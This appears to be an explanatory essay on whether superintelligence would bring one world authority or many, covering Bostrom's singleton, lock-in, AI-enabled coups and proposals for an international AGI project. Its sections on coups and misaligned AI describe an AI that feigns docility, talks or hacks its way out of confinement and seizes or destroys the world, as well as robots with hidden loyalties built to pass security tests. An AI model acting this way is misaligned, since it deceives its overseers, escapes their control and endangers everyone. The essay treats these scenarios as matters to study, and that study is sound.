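# Political order after artificial superintelligence: one system or many

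## What would count as a single system, and what as a plural one

The question of political order after artificial superintelligence is who would govern, and by what rules, if people built machines far more capable than themselves. The world might come under one authority or stay divided among several powers, or competition might push it into an arrangement nobody chose. Philosophers have written about these possibilities since the early 2000s, and by the autumn of 2026 the heads of large AI companies were arguing about some of them in public.

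*Superintelligence* means AI that far exceeds the best humans, and human organisations, at nearly all cognitive work. This is a higher standard than *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which is AI that can do nearly every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. The *singularity* is a period in which AI drives technical change faster than people can follow or forecast. It is usually said to start when AI systems take over the work of improving AI. *Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) wrote that nobody had yet solved this problem, though they suspected that enough time and effort would solve it.

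Superintelligence does not exist, but people are asking about its politics now because some of those who build AI think it is close. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, who leads AI work at Meta, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving". According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, he was implicitly reacting to a mathematician at the rival company Anthropic who believed he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of its Claude model, though nobody had verified the proof. The same month, Teslo (2026) reported in *Handing over humanity*, after three weeks in San Francisco, that many people there regard giving up control to a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, cited unnamed sources who described a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity will,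 and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, denied holding any such view. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* quotes his reply that handing governance to AI is "a terrible idea" and that the old argument against autocracy applies to it word for word.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, makes a different complaint in *The Silent Consensus* (2026), an essay OpenAI published as his own opinion. He argues that engineers have plenty of plans for flying cars and fusion but lack "a positive vision of our institutional future".

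Every argument about political order after superintelligence applies only if somebody builds it. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, rejects the claim that its arrival is inevitable, and OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* includes a commitment never to build it if that would mean giving up human control. The claim that a world government *could* last a million years may also be true even if nobody ever founds one, and it would not be a reason to found one.

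### Bostrom's singleton

The usual term for the unified case, "singleton", comes from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford. In set theory, a singleton is a set with one member. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, applied the word to a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". This agency would have at least two powers: it could prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it could effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

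A *multipolar order*, unlike a singleton, has several independent powers, none able to overrule the rest. The present world is multipolar, and the United Nations does not change that because it cannot overrule the United States or China. A superpower that outranked every other power would still not be a singleton if its rivals could threaten it.

A system can count as single within a limited region of space. Bostrom points out that a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or an alien civilisation lay within reach. Two singletons could also exist at once if they were too far apart to affect each other.

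The form of the agency matters much less than its powers. A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship could qualify as a singleton. So could a superintelligent machine, if nothing else were strong enough to threaten it or thwart its plans. Bostrom also includes cases with no ruler. Suppose a moral code requires its followers to give one another preferential treatment. Once enough people have adopted it and can monitor one another well enough, being an outsider becomes a disadvantage, so the holdouts join out of self-interest and the code spreads to everyone. If the code is also prescriptive enough to make world society pursue goals in a coordinated way, Bostrom counts the result as a singleton. He says the same of a world in which all sufficiently advanced cultures come to accept fundamentally the same values, where the "agency" would consist of the values and the people who hold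 them. Pablo's entry on the term for the Effective Altruism Forum states the requirement more loosely, saying that humanity has to behave "roughly like a coherent agent".

So a *world government*, meaning a state with a monopoly of legitimate force over all of human civilisation, is only one kind of singleton. On Bostrom's account, every kind can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races, in which each party does what makes sense for itself and everyone ends up worse off.

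A singleton need not be monolithic. Bostrom compares it to a liberal democratic state, where many people pursue largely unrelated goals and the inhabitants or their representatives can decide what the state does. He thinks some singletons would have the vices of a large bureaucracy, such as rigidity and micromanagement, but others might not.

In October 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly described to his staff three ways of governing superintelligence. Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026), a Chinese article relaying a story in The Information, lists them as an international inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency, a merger of the main AI laboratories, and one company far enough ahead to stop its competitors. Altman leaned towards the inspectorate and opposed the dominant company. The inspectorate would not be a singleton by Bostrom's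 test, because it would check powerful AI models without taxing anyone or allocating territory, and the states behind it would keep their armies. A merged laboratory would not be one either, because it would still answer to some government. The dominant company comes closest, but it would fail the test unless it could hold off governments as well as competitors.

Bostrom's *singleton hypothesis* is that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. He calls this an open question but thinks it is "more likely true than not". One reason he gives is that people have gone from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international bodies, a trend that would lead to one order at the top if it continues. Another is that better surveillance and reliable lie detection might make a singleton easier to set up, although he thinks wider use of cryptography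 could make centralised kinds harder.

The singleton hypothesis is a weaker forecast than it may sound, because Bostrom gives no date or probability and the concept of a singleton is very broad. Someone who is sure that sovereign states will never merge can still accept the hypothesis if they expect everyone's values to converge eventually, so evidence for it is not necessarily evidence for a world government.

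### Authorities and philosophies

People who hope for "one system", or dread it, may mean a single top authority or a single political philosophy that everyone lives by. A political philosophy here is whatever determines who may rule and what they may demand of others, such as liberalism, socialism, or the law of a particular faith. The number of top authorities can differ from the number of political philosophies.

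A single authority could govern societies with many different philosophies. Bostrom imagines a superintelligent machine that guarantees security, and perhaps carries out a few other minimal tasks of government, but is almost undetectable in daily life. Under it, a monastery state and a libertarian port city could exist side by side, each free to run its own affairs and neither able to conquer the other.

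The phrase "world government" tends to bring to mind one authority with one philosophy. Finnveden and colleagues list goals that an AI-based institution might preserve, including ensuring that people revere a particular religion. If an institution with that goal had uncontested military and economic dominance, the whole world would have one ruler and one creed.

The present world is an example of many authorities with many philosophies. A more distant example would be independent groups leaving Earth in different directions, each with its own constitution, until no common body could reunite them.

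A world of many authorities with one philosophy is hard to classify, because Bostrom's definition of a singleton covers only some such worlds. If every advanced culture held fundamentally the same goals, he would call them a singleton even though none of them ruled the others. But a shared doctrine does not guarantee shared goals. The Soviet Union and China both professed Marxism-Leninism in 1969, and their troops fought each other on the border that year. A world of nationalist states would be a clearer example. Every government would agree that a state should put its own people first, and this principle would bring them into conflict because each would apply it to a different people. That world would have one political philosophy and plainly be multipolar. A common creed creates a singleton in Bostrom's sense only if it gives everyone the same aim, rather than different aims that share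 a description.

Neither count determines whether humans or machines hold office, which is what much of the November quarrel was about. Scott Alexander's *Against Against Handover* describes several ways aligned AI might govern in human interests. In the mildest, AI soldiers are loyal to democracy and refuse to serve a would-be tyrant. In another, voters elect an AI president. In a third, every citizen has an AI delegate that has learned their political preferences and negotiates with everyone else's. Alexander says all of this is speculative. Any of these arrangements could exist in one country while its neighbours kept their human governments, leaving the world as multipolar as before. A democratic world republic would be a singleton even with no AI in office.

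### Lock-in

A singleton is not permanent by definition. Bostrom says only that one *might* be perpetually stable once formed, if surveillance and similar technologies let it head off internal challengers. Writers call it *lock-in* when an order or a value becomes hard to dislodge, and they define the term in at least two ways.

Finnveden and colleagues say that an important feature of humanity's long-run future becomes locked in at a certain time if there is notable uncertainty before then about how it will turn out, and afterwards only a much smaller set of possibilities has any real probability. These probabilities are those of an imaginary observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours but still treats the weather, or the exact DNA of future people, as chance. Someone who knows less than this observer can then say that an institution is 50 percent likely to be very stable,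 meaning that they are unsure what the observer would predict.

They are most concerned about *global value lock-in*. This is a change from a situation where powerful actors might end up with many different values to one where they all hold values from a much narrower range and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. This definition includes lock-in that eventually ends, as long as it lasts for millions of years and makes a substantial difference to how valuable the future is.

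In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defined lock-in differently, as happening when key aspects of a civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change". Finnveden and colleagues see a difficulty with this definition because it depends on what somebody is able to do. If all officials were AI systems designed to cherish a certain constitution, they could rewrite it at any time but never would. Whether change is "almost impossible" in this case depends on whether being unwilling counts as being unable. The probability definition avoids this difficulty, since the chance of change is tiny whatever the reason. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge, however, that it does not distinguish a society that rashly freezes its first guess from one that has reflected for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind, though it remains willing to.

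On either definition, unity is distinct from lock-in. A democratic world republic could leave nearly every policy open to the next election. Avoiding a singleton also does not guarantee that the future stays open, because division can become permanent. Finnveden and colleagues count it as lock-in if independent groups spread through space in different directions and global coordination becomes permanently infeasible.

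### The main views

Some expect whoever builds superintelligence first to govern the world, because AI that improves AI could give its owner a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) takes this possibility seriously. Others expect states to unite, either by agreement or under pressure from dangers that none of them can handle alone. Still others expect power to stay divided instead, and OpenAI says it wants this, at least among companies. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi explores an *evolutionary future*, in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Some expect a single authority to keep the peace and protect many different societies under it. Others think one political philosophy will prevail, whether or not one authority does.

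## The view that whoever builds superintelligence first will govern the world

The argument that the first builder of superintelligence would end up governing the world runs like this:

1. If alignment works, the builder decides whose orders the AI follows.
2. The AI becomes good enough to improve AI. This sets off an *intelligence explosion*, meaning rapid growth in AI ability caused by AI improving AI, and the builder soon has superintelligence while nobody else does.
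3. Superintelligence gives the builder a decisive strategic advantage.
4. The builder can then rule the world or hand power back, and nobody else can make that choice for it.

Bostrom made this case at length in *Superintelligence* (2014). The most direct recent version is *AGI and World Government*, which William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar wrote in January 2026 for Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI. They call it work in progress and acknowledge that the first builder might not end up governing the world, because progress could hit bottlenecks while competitors catch up, or governments could coordinate. But they think an intelligence explosion is fairly likely, and that the stakes justify planning for an AI project becoming a de facto world government.

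Whoever controls the AI gains the power that its abilities provide. Someone has to write the AI's constitution or model specification, the document that says how it should behave. MacAskill and Hadshar think the most obvious arrangement gives the project's governing board the final say on what unclear parts of the document mean and on any changes to it. The board would then control the project's AI systems and any systems they build.

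Bostrom's account of the intelligence explosion shows how a short lead could become a huge one. He treats the speed of improvement as the effort going into improving a system, divided by how hard the system is to improve. At first, most of the effort comes from people. After a point he calls the *crossover*, most of it comes from the system itself, so every gain in ability increases the effort behind the next gain. Suppose a project needs nine months to get from human-level AI to the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence, and its nearest rival is six months behind. The leader finishes in month twelve. The rival would not reach the crossover until month fifteen, which gives the leader three months to shut the rival down before then. Much of the view depends on whether real AI progress would speed up like this.

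MacAskill and Hadshar suggest that a decisive strategic advantage might consist of automating more than 99 percent of the economy, building an army very quickly, disarming every other military without bloodshed, and stopping anyone else from developing superintelligence. They say this is speculative and depends on how fast the intelligence explosion goes, how long it lasts, and how far the leading project can carry it through without outside help.

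In the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post about Bostrom's chapter, one reader argued that the leader might only need to overpower the world's armies, which account for a small part of the economy, rather than out-produce everyone else. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that even this would take an enormous jump in productivity. A team with a billion-dollar budget could become 1,000 times more productive and still be smaller than the world's militaries, and a 10,000-fold increase would give it only a modest share of world output.

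### Companies, states and coalitions

Forethought compares projects run by a private company, a single government and a group of governments, and thinks the company is the least likely to end up ruling the world. The company's own government starts with far more military and police power, can monitor the company, and can take it over by force, or threaten to, once it is clearly becoming too powerful. In the United States, the Defense Production Act might provide the legal means to intervene. According to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), the Act lets the executive compel companies to accept defence contracts and lets the president control the supply of essential materials and services. Together these powers might amount to a ban on training the most advanced models outside a government project. Christiano likewise thought an economically dominant firm would be much more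 likely to have its assets confiscated than to succeed in seizing the world's.

This check works only if the government acts in time. Bostrom warned that intelligence agencies might not see an intelligence explosion coming, and that politicians might ignore them if they did. A government that seizes a company's superintelligence also takes over the company's advantage, and could then use it to rule the world itself.

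A government building superintelligence cannot be nationalised as a company can. If it is a democracy, its courts, legislature and voters can restrain it, and other states can also put pressure on it. Forethought suggests that other countries might threaten war, or withhold components needed for making advanced chips, until the leading country gave them the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system). Bostrom adds that a powerful state might steal a foreign project or destroy it. All of these would have to happen early, because threats would have little effect once the leading country could disarm the states making them.

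A coalition of governments would be harder for outsiders to stop. It would have more military power, might contain the whole chip supply chain, and would face fewer potential enemies. By this reasoning, a coalition is the most likely of the three to become a world government. Forethought also favours this kind of project, which is consistent because MacAskill and Hadshar expect the members to restrain one another. But a coalition would replace some outside checks with internal ones that nobody has yet tried on a project like this.

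### A small group with loyal machines

The people who build a weapon often don't control it. Bostrom's example is the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak. Its scientists and engineers worked for the US military, which took orders from a government answerable to an electorate of roughly a tenth of the world's adults. Grace commented that the United States might plausibly have used the bomb to dominate the world, but that a small group inside the country would have struggled to do so.

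Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) why advanced AI might make it much easier for a small group to seize power. Even the most powerful rulers have always needed soldiers to fight and officials to carry out orders, and enough refusals can bring a ruler down. The plotters of the August 1991 coup in the Soviet Union included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, but the coup collapsed within three days, after elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. If AI systems did the work of those troops and obeyed the plotters, the plotters would not need soldiers to cooperate.

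Davidson and his colleagues describe three ways a person or small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state or a general could openly replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to him personally. The head of an AI project could build in a secret loyalty, so that military robots passed every security test and later took part in a coup. Or a few senior people could keep the best AI for themselves and use its skill in strategy, hacking, persuasion and weapons design to gain power until they could seize control. They propose that AI developers enforce rules against such uses, audit their systems for hidden loyalties and share their strongest models with several independent bodies. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

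The danger of a coup depends on whom the machines obey. AI soldiers loyal to democracy, like the ones Scott Alexander imagines, would make a coup harder than it is with human soldiers. But if secret loyalties are hard to detect, a country might not find out whether its AI soldiers were loyal to democracy until somebody gave them an illegal order.

A coup of this kind requires an advantage only over the plotters' own country, which is much less than an advantage over the world. If that country led in AI, the plotters would also take over its lead. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) therefore treats "human takeover", by whoever controls superintelligence, as a separate danger from AI that escapes human control. Among other precautions, it recommends spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries.

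### Rule by a misaligned AI

If alignment fails, the builder does not control the superintelligence, which could itself become the ruler. Bostrom thought this possibility extremely important because the system would hold power before its owners did.

He imagines a takeover in four phases. First, scientists build an AI that can improve itself with their help. Second, it surpasses them at AI design and quickly becomes superintelligent. Third, it prepares in secret, acting docile while it gains money, computing power and human helpers. If its makers have confined it to an isolated computer, it might persuade them to connect it to the internet or hack its way out. Fourth, it acts openly, perhaps by killing everyone with a weapon it has already distributed, or perhaps by covering the Earth with its own factories and power plants. An AI that did this would be a singleton, but it would have no people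 left to govern.

Daniel Kokotajlo, replying to Grace's post, suggested that an AI could take over without a war between humans and machines, by advising one side in a human war and somehow being in charge when the war ended. He compared this to the Spanish conquest of Mexico and Peru, where a few hundred men won with the help of local rebels.

Alignment is the most direct check, and prepared defences are another. Christiano accepted that a sophisticated AI might do well in an all-out conflict with the unprepared world of 2014, but said he would be surprised if the world were still unprepared by the time human-level AI looked plausible.

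A human coup could also lead to an AI takeover. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* observed that a person who uses AI to seize power has to trust the AI and cannot easily use other people to control it. If the AI is misaligned, it can take the power for itself. A plotter therefore has a selfish reason to worry about alignment, although someone reckless enough to attempt a coup may not worry enough.

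### Would the leader use its advantage?

A leader with a decisive strategic advantage might decline to use it. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not conquer the world, although intellectuals such as Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann advocated launching or threatening a first strike. In 1946 the United States offered to put nuclear technology under an international agency, and Stalin refused.

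Bostrom gives several reasons why people hold back from seizing more power. A state usually values additional territory less than the territory it already has, so it will not risk everything for a ten percent chance of a tenfold expansion. People accept moral limits. They know that revolutions often fail to produce what their leaders promised, and that conquest is expensive. Conspirators also have reason to fear one another. If 60 members of a group of 100 can disenfranchise the other 40, then 35 of the 60 can do the same to the remaining 25, and so on, which gives everyone a reason to leave the rules alone.

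He thinks superintelligence would weaken many of these restraints. It might help a leader foresee more clearly what would happen after a takeover. It would also make a takeover easier and less deadly. A country that could disarm all the others at the press of a button, with no deaths, would be much more tempted than the Americans were in 1945. An AI acting for itself might have no moral limits or fear of risk, and it would have no fellow conspirators. A human leader with a loyal AI workforce would need very few. The leader's conscience would remain, and it would no doubt restrain some leaders.

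The American example is not very strong evidence for restraint, because the United States may not have had a decisive advantage to give up. Another commenter on Grace's post noted that the Soviet Union had recovered after Germany took much of its territory and industry in 1941 and 1942. He guessed that losing a few cities to atomic bombs would only have prompted it to overrun the rest of Europe.

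Even a leader with no wish to rule would have to decide whether to let others build superintelligence. If it let them, it would lose its advantage, and the next country to get ahead might be less scrupulous. If it stopped them, it would already be using one of the powers that define a singleton, even if it governed little else. MacAskill and Hadshar accept that the first project might give power back by publishing its models or handing them to political leaders, but that would still be the project's choice. The possibility of restraint is therefore a good reason to doubt that the first builder will govern the world, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it would get to choose who does.

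### Forethought's design for a coalition

MacAskill and Hadshar ask how to set up an AGI project that might become a world government. Their answers are tentative, and they claim only that the possibility of world government makes each proposal more desirable.

They want the project to be government-led, because companies did not design their boards to exercise political power and have never tested them in that role. By default, a company's AGI would obey either the chief executive or the company's governance structure. In the second case, the chief executive might still outwit or ignore the board. Otherwise, power would rest with the largest shareholders. They also expect the government to take over a private project eventually, and to do so in a hurry and without involving other countries.

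They prefer several governments to one because the others could resist if one became authoritarian. They would limit membership to democracies, partly because the United States is unlikely to give up enough power for a global democracy. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), MacAskill attributes most of the gains from such a project to a monopoly on developing AGI and to preventing the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, one of his ranked aims is that no single country should control superintelligence. Yet to keep the plan feasible, Forethought would let the United States "call the shots day to day" and limit the other members' influence. If the other members cannot overrule the United States on important decisions, the project is closer to rule by one country than it appears.

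The arrangement would be explicitly temporary, because designing a good world government is very hard and people would do it better later, with more thought and help from AGI. The precedent is Intelsat, the US-led international project that built the first global communications satellite network. Its members agreed in advance to renegotiate its governance after a fixed period. But Intelsat could not overpower its members, whereas a coalition with a decisive strategic advantage might refuse to renegotiate, and no outside court could force it to. The deadline would have more force if the coalition's AI systems were built to stop obeying the interim board once its term ran out.

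Under Forethought's proposal, each country would have a fixed number of votes. After AGI, populations could grow very fast through digital citizens, or through artificial wombs and robot child-rearers. Under one person, one vote, the fastest-growing country could then take over. One country, one vote would give people in each of about 100 small countries at least 100 times the voting power of an American. Forethought would instead weight countries' votes and then freeze the weights, though it admits that the weights could become very disproportionate as populations changed.

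The coalition would give countries outside it major benefits and credible assurances that it would not later violate their sovereignty. Without these, those countries might steal the model weights, cut corners on safety to catch up, or bomb the project. The assurances are hard to make credible, since outsiders could not punish the coalition for breaking them once it had a decisive advantage.

### Counting the people with a say

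Forethought also uses arithmetic to defend a coalition of democracies as an alternative to a global democracy. It says that going from one ruler to 100 million represented people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, while going from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion is a gain of only about one. The second step starts from a larger number than the first one reaches. Measured from 100 million, it is an 80-fold increase, or nearly two orders of magnitude, which is still far smaller than the first gain.

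Counting in orders of magnitude makes sense for something with steeply diminishing returns. Moral diversity, the paper's concern, is probably like that, because the second thousand people in a group will add fewer new moral views than the first thousand. But someone who thinks each person is owed a say should count people one by one. On that count, the first move gives a say to 100 million people and the second to another 7.9 billion.

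Headcount is a poor measure even of moral diversity, since a thousand people from all over the world may hold a wider range of moral views than a million people from one city. Forethought cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 percent of respondents approved of being governed by a strong leader or by the military, compared with 31 percent in the countries most likely to join the coalition. MacAskill and Hadshar use these figures to argue that a global democracy might be more likely to turn authoritarian. But if the figures are right, the people left out hold political views that are much less common inside the coalition, so including them would add a good deal of diversity. The argument for excluding them is that some of this diversity is dangerous, which may be true but is not supported by comparing orders of magnitude.

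Having a vote is also different from having power. A hundred million voters might elect a board of twelve, which would give the AI its orders. If the board later cancelled elections, the number of people with a say would immediately fall from a hundred million to twelve. Whether the board succeeded would depend on whether the AI systems kept obeying it, and this would be just as true with 8 billion voters.

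## The view that states will unite by agreement or under pressure

States might form a common government even if nobody gains a decisive strategic advantage. Political units have grown larger over thousands of years, and some people expect this to continue until only one is left. Others think weapons will become too dangerous for separate states to control, or that AI will let governments make agreements they cannot make today.

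### From half a million units to 193

For most of human history, bands and villages answered to no higher authority. In *From Autonomous Villages to the State*, a lecture published in 2005, the anthropologist Carneiro estimated that the number of independent political units peaked at about half a million around 1500 BC. Villages kept growing and splitting after that, but larger units absorbed them faster than new ones appeared, until only 193 independent units remained. He thought this trend would clearly end in the political unification of the world.

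War plays a large part in Carneiro's explanation. In the Amazon forest, the losers of a war could move away and farm elsewhere, so villages stayed independent. On the coast of Peru, farmers lived in river valleys surrounded by desert, mountains and sea. Once a valley was full, the losers had nowhere to go and had to submit. This produced chiefdoms of several villages and, later, kingdoms. If he is right, the trend is better evidence that conquest can unite people than that agreement can.

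The political scientist Taagepera (1997), in *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, measured the trend using the *effective number* of states, which gives more weight to large ones. If p is each state's share of the world's land, the effective number is N = 1/Σp². Four states with 45, 29, 21 and 5 percent of the land have an effective number of 3, the same as three equal states.

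Working mainly from historical atlases, Taagepera estimated that the effective number of polities, measured by land area, fell from close to a million before the first large states to 24 in 1995. The best-fitting curve is N = 1300e^(−0.0019t), where t is the year AD. It halves about every 365 years and reaches one around 3800. The curve for population reaches one around 4300, and a curve fitted to both reaches it around 4000.

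Earlier projections expected a world state much sooner than recent ones do. Taagepera reports that Naroll, in 1967, gave even odds of a world state by 2200, and that Carneiro's figures from 1978 pointed to about 2300. Naroll had assumed that there would always be a state at least as large as the Soviet Union, which broke up in 1991. In *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead*, Taagepera and Nemčok (2024) put the date at about 3700 based on area and 5000 based on population, with a combined estimate of 4600. They warn that projections are not predictions. Their population-based date is seven centuries later than the one projected in 1997.

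Recent history does not follow these curves closely. The effective number by area was only 9 in 1925, when the British Empire was at its largest, so the world had become more fragmented by 1995. Taagepera found no lasting fall in the effective number by population since about AD 100. He also notes that empires often set new records for size by taking thinly populated steppe, desert or tundra, and that states have now claimed almost all such land. *Cycles of Rise and Fall, Upsweeps and Collapses* argues that the trend has continued despite decolonisation. Its evidence is the succession of ever larger leading powers, from the Dutch to the British to the Americans, but a leading power does not govern the others.

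Even a curve that fit past data perfectly would reveal little about the world after superintelligence. Taagepera found sudden jumps in the size of the largest states around 3000 BC, 600 BC and AD 1600. He links the second to better ways of governing at a distance, such as relay stations for messengers, and the third to inventions such as the compass and the telegraph. If AI could supervise or replace millions of officials, it might cause another jump, and nobody could predict its date from the earlier curve.

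Assadi draws a different lesson from the same history, noting that no state has ever ruled the whole world. Similarly, evolution has produced increasingly complex organisms and societies, but no organism has included all of life, at least since life's very beginning. This is only weak evidence against a future world state, because for most of history nobody had the technology to govern the planet. It is a better reason to doubt that states must keep growing until one rules the world. Assadi also warns against considering only existing institutions. Someone in AD 600 who wondered which state would control the Middle East and North Africa would probably have thought of the Persians or the Byzantines and missed the rise of Islam.

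### Wendt's five stages

In *Why a World State is Inevitable*, the international relations theorist Wendt (2003) goes beyond extrapolation by arguing that a system of separate states contains the causes of its own end. He guesses that a world state will emerge within 100 to 200 years, although his argument does not depend on the date. This state would have a monopoly on legitimate organised violence, but it would not need a single army or leader, and it could leave culture, the economy and local politics to its members. Wendt thinks a completed European Union would qualify if it covered the globe.

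One cause is military technology. States that cannot trust each other arm themselves, and when some get better weapons, others have to match them or perish. War therefore becomes more destructive, and a state has to be larger to protect its people. Wendt takes part of this argument from Daniel Deudney, who compared states to billiard balls before nuclear weapons and to eggs after them, since a determined attack could then easily break them.

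But Wendt does not think fear of war is enough. Nuclear powers can deter one another, so they may prefer a standoff to giving up sovereignty. Founding any state out of fear is also a problem because each party has reason not to disarm until a common power exists and can protect it, even if everyone might be safer under one.

The other cause is what Wendt, following Hegel, calls the *struggle for recognition*. To recognise someone is to accept that they have a legitimate standing that limits what you may do to them. People want this for themselves and for the groups they belong to, and sometimes risk their lives for it. Wendt argues that unequal recognition is unstable because people who lack it resist when they can, and because recognition extracted from a slave is worth little to the master. He describes five stages:

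1. **A system of states.** States treat each other as enemies without rights. Either one conquers another, or they exhaust themselves and agree to recognise each other.
2. **A society of states.** States accept each other's sovereignty but still fight limited wars. As wars become costlier, people press their leaders to stop.
3. **A world society.** States settle disputes peacefully and recognise each other's citizens, but nobody has to help the victim of an aggressor.
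4. **Collective security.** All states defend each one. Any of them can still leave the system and rearm.
5. **A world state.** Members give up the right to decide for themselves whom to fight, and can enforce recognition through common law.

The stages need not follow in strict order, and states may slip back. Great powers are the hardest to persuade because they can refuse without much harm to themselves. Wendt expects them to give in as destructive weapons spread to small states and armed groups, and as smaller powers federate to balance the great powers. In a later interview with Science 2.0, he still ranked recognition above technology as the main cause.

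Wendt's word "inevitable" is hard to defend. He reasonably allows for outside shocks such as an asteroid, a plague or ecological collapse. But he says that any step backwards will eventually be balanced by two steps forward, without saying how long that might take, so another century of separate states, or even a return to wars of conquest, would not refute him.

A people can also seek recognition by demanding a state of its own. Nationalist movements have done this since 1945, and the number of states has risen as a result. Wendt replies that nations must be recognised as separate before they can join something larger. That may explain why empires broke up, but it doesn't show that the resulting nations will merge. Citizens who are content with one another may become prouder of their state's distinct character and more willing to confront its neighbours, which is closer to what Hegel expected.

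Superintelligence could also weaken the pressure on great powers to unite. Wendt assumes that weak states and groups will be able to threaten strong ones, which may not be true if one country can disarm all the others. He thinks an empire that denies its subjects recognition will eventually collapse, partly because suppressing people takes a lot of resources, but it would take fewer with loyal AI soldiers and officials.

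### Bostrom's argument from necessity

Wendt mentions weapons in the hands of the weak as one pressure among several. Bostrom makes such technology the main reason for global enforcement in his 2019 *vulnerable world hypothesis*. He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed. A black ball would be an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it, and humanity cannot put a ball back.

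Bostrom's best-known example is "easy nukes". Making a nuclear bomb requires uranium or plutonium that is hard to produce, but nobody knew this until physicists worked it out. Suppose it had turned out that anyone could make one from common household materials. If only one person in a million wanted to use such a bomb, that would be 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. Punishing them afterwards would not save the cities they attacked, so the police would have to stop every one of them beforehand. A single country with weak policing would endanger everyone else.

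The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*. In this condition, governments cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes, the world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives, including destructive ones. If nuclear weapons were easy to make, every country would need much better policing, and the world would need a way to compel countries that refused. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, which AI would monitor for signs of bomb-making.

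Other black balls would require less intrusion into private life. If a new weapon gave states a strong reason to attack first, a global authority might need to control governments but not watch ordinary people.

Bostrom's hypothesis is conditional, and he does not claim to know that there is a "black ball", an invention that would by default devastate civilisation. Superintelligence could make a black ball more likely by helping small groups design weapons, or less likely by improving vaccines and other defences. Even a dangerous invention might depend on a few rare materials or machines, and states could then control the suppliers without a world government. Bostrom treats the hypothesis as one reason for stronger policing and global governance, to be weighed against other considerations such as the danger of tyranny.

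The world might also need global enforcement and not get it. The problem Wendt finds in Hobbes applies here, since each government could agree that someone ought to enforce the rules but refuse to submit to an enforcer. A disaster that civilisation survived might change this. Wendt suggests that the memory of a regional nuclear war could push states together, as memories of the world wars encouraged European integration.

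### Agreements that AI could make possible

Governments often fail to make deals that would benefit all of them. Assadi uses the political scientist James Fearon's 1995 account of war to explain why. Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100. Each would lose 10 by fighting, and the first would have a 60 percent chance of winning. War is then worth 50 to the first country and 30 to the second, so both are better off with any division that gives the first between 50 and 70.

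They may miss this deal because each has *private information* about its own strength and resolve. A government can bluff, and telling the truth may be dangerous. The United States, for example, might struggle to prove that its nuclear forces would survive a first strike without revealing details that help an enemy destroy them. Assadi suggests that future cryptography could help. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show a claim is true without revealing anything else, so states might one day disclose only the facts that matter to a negotiation. Reliable lie detection could reveal a leader's resolve, and AI negotiators might be able to share more about their intentions than people can.

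Countries that agree about their strength still face a *commitment problem*. If one country receives 60 percent of a disputed territory, it becomes stronger and may come back for the rest. Nobody can enforce agreements between sovereign states the way courts enforce contracts between companies. To address this, each state could deposit a large sum that it would forfeit by breaking the treaty. Rivals could also jointly build "treaty bots", machines that enforce an agreement without needing either side's permission.

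AI advisers might also prevent plain mistakes. Assadi thinks the German, Russian and Austrian leaders might have avoided the First World War if they had realised how large it would become. Greater wealth could help too. A rich neighbour is more tempting to rob, but a rich state usually cares less about each additional gain.

The 2015 Underhanded C Contest is a reason for caution about treaty bots. Entrants in this annual competition write programs that look correct to expert readers but secretly do something malicious. That year, the organisers and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, set a task based on an imaginary disarmament treaty. The software had to confirm that an object was a real nuclear weapon without revealing its design. The winner wrote a program that could wrongly approve an object containing very little fissile material, which would let a country take credit for dismantling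 weapons it had kept.

Better programming tools might have prevented the winning trick, but rivals could still misunderstand or deceive each other about what their shared code does. Some writers expect AGI systems to avoid this problem by showing one another their code and rewriting themselves so that they will keep their promises. Assadi doubts anyone can be confident of this. If these systems resemble today's neural networks, reading their code may reveal little about what they will do, and AI may improve deception as much as verification.

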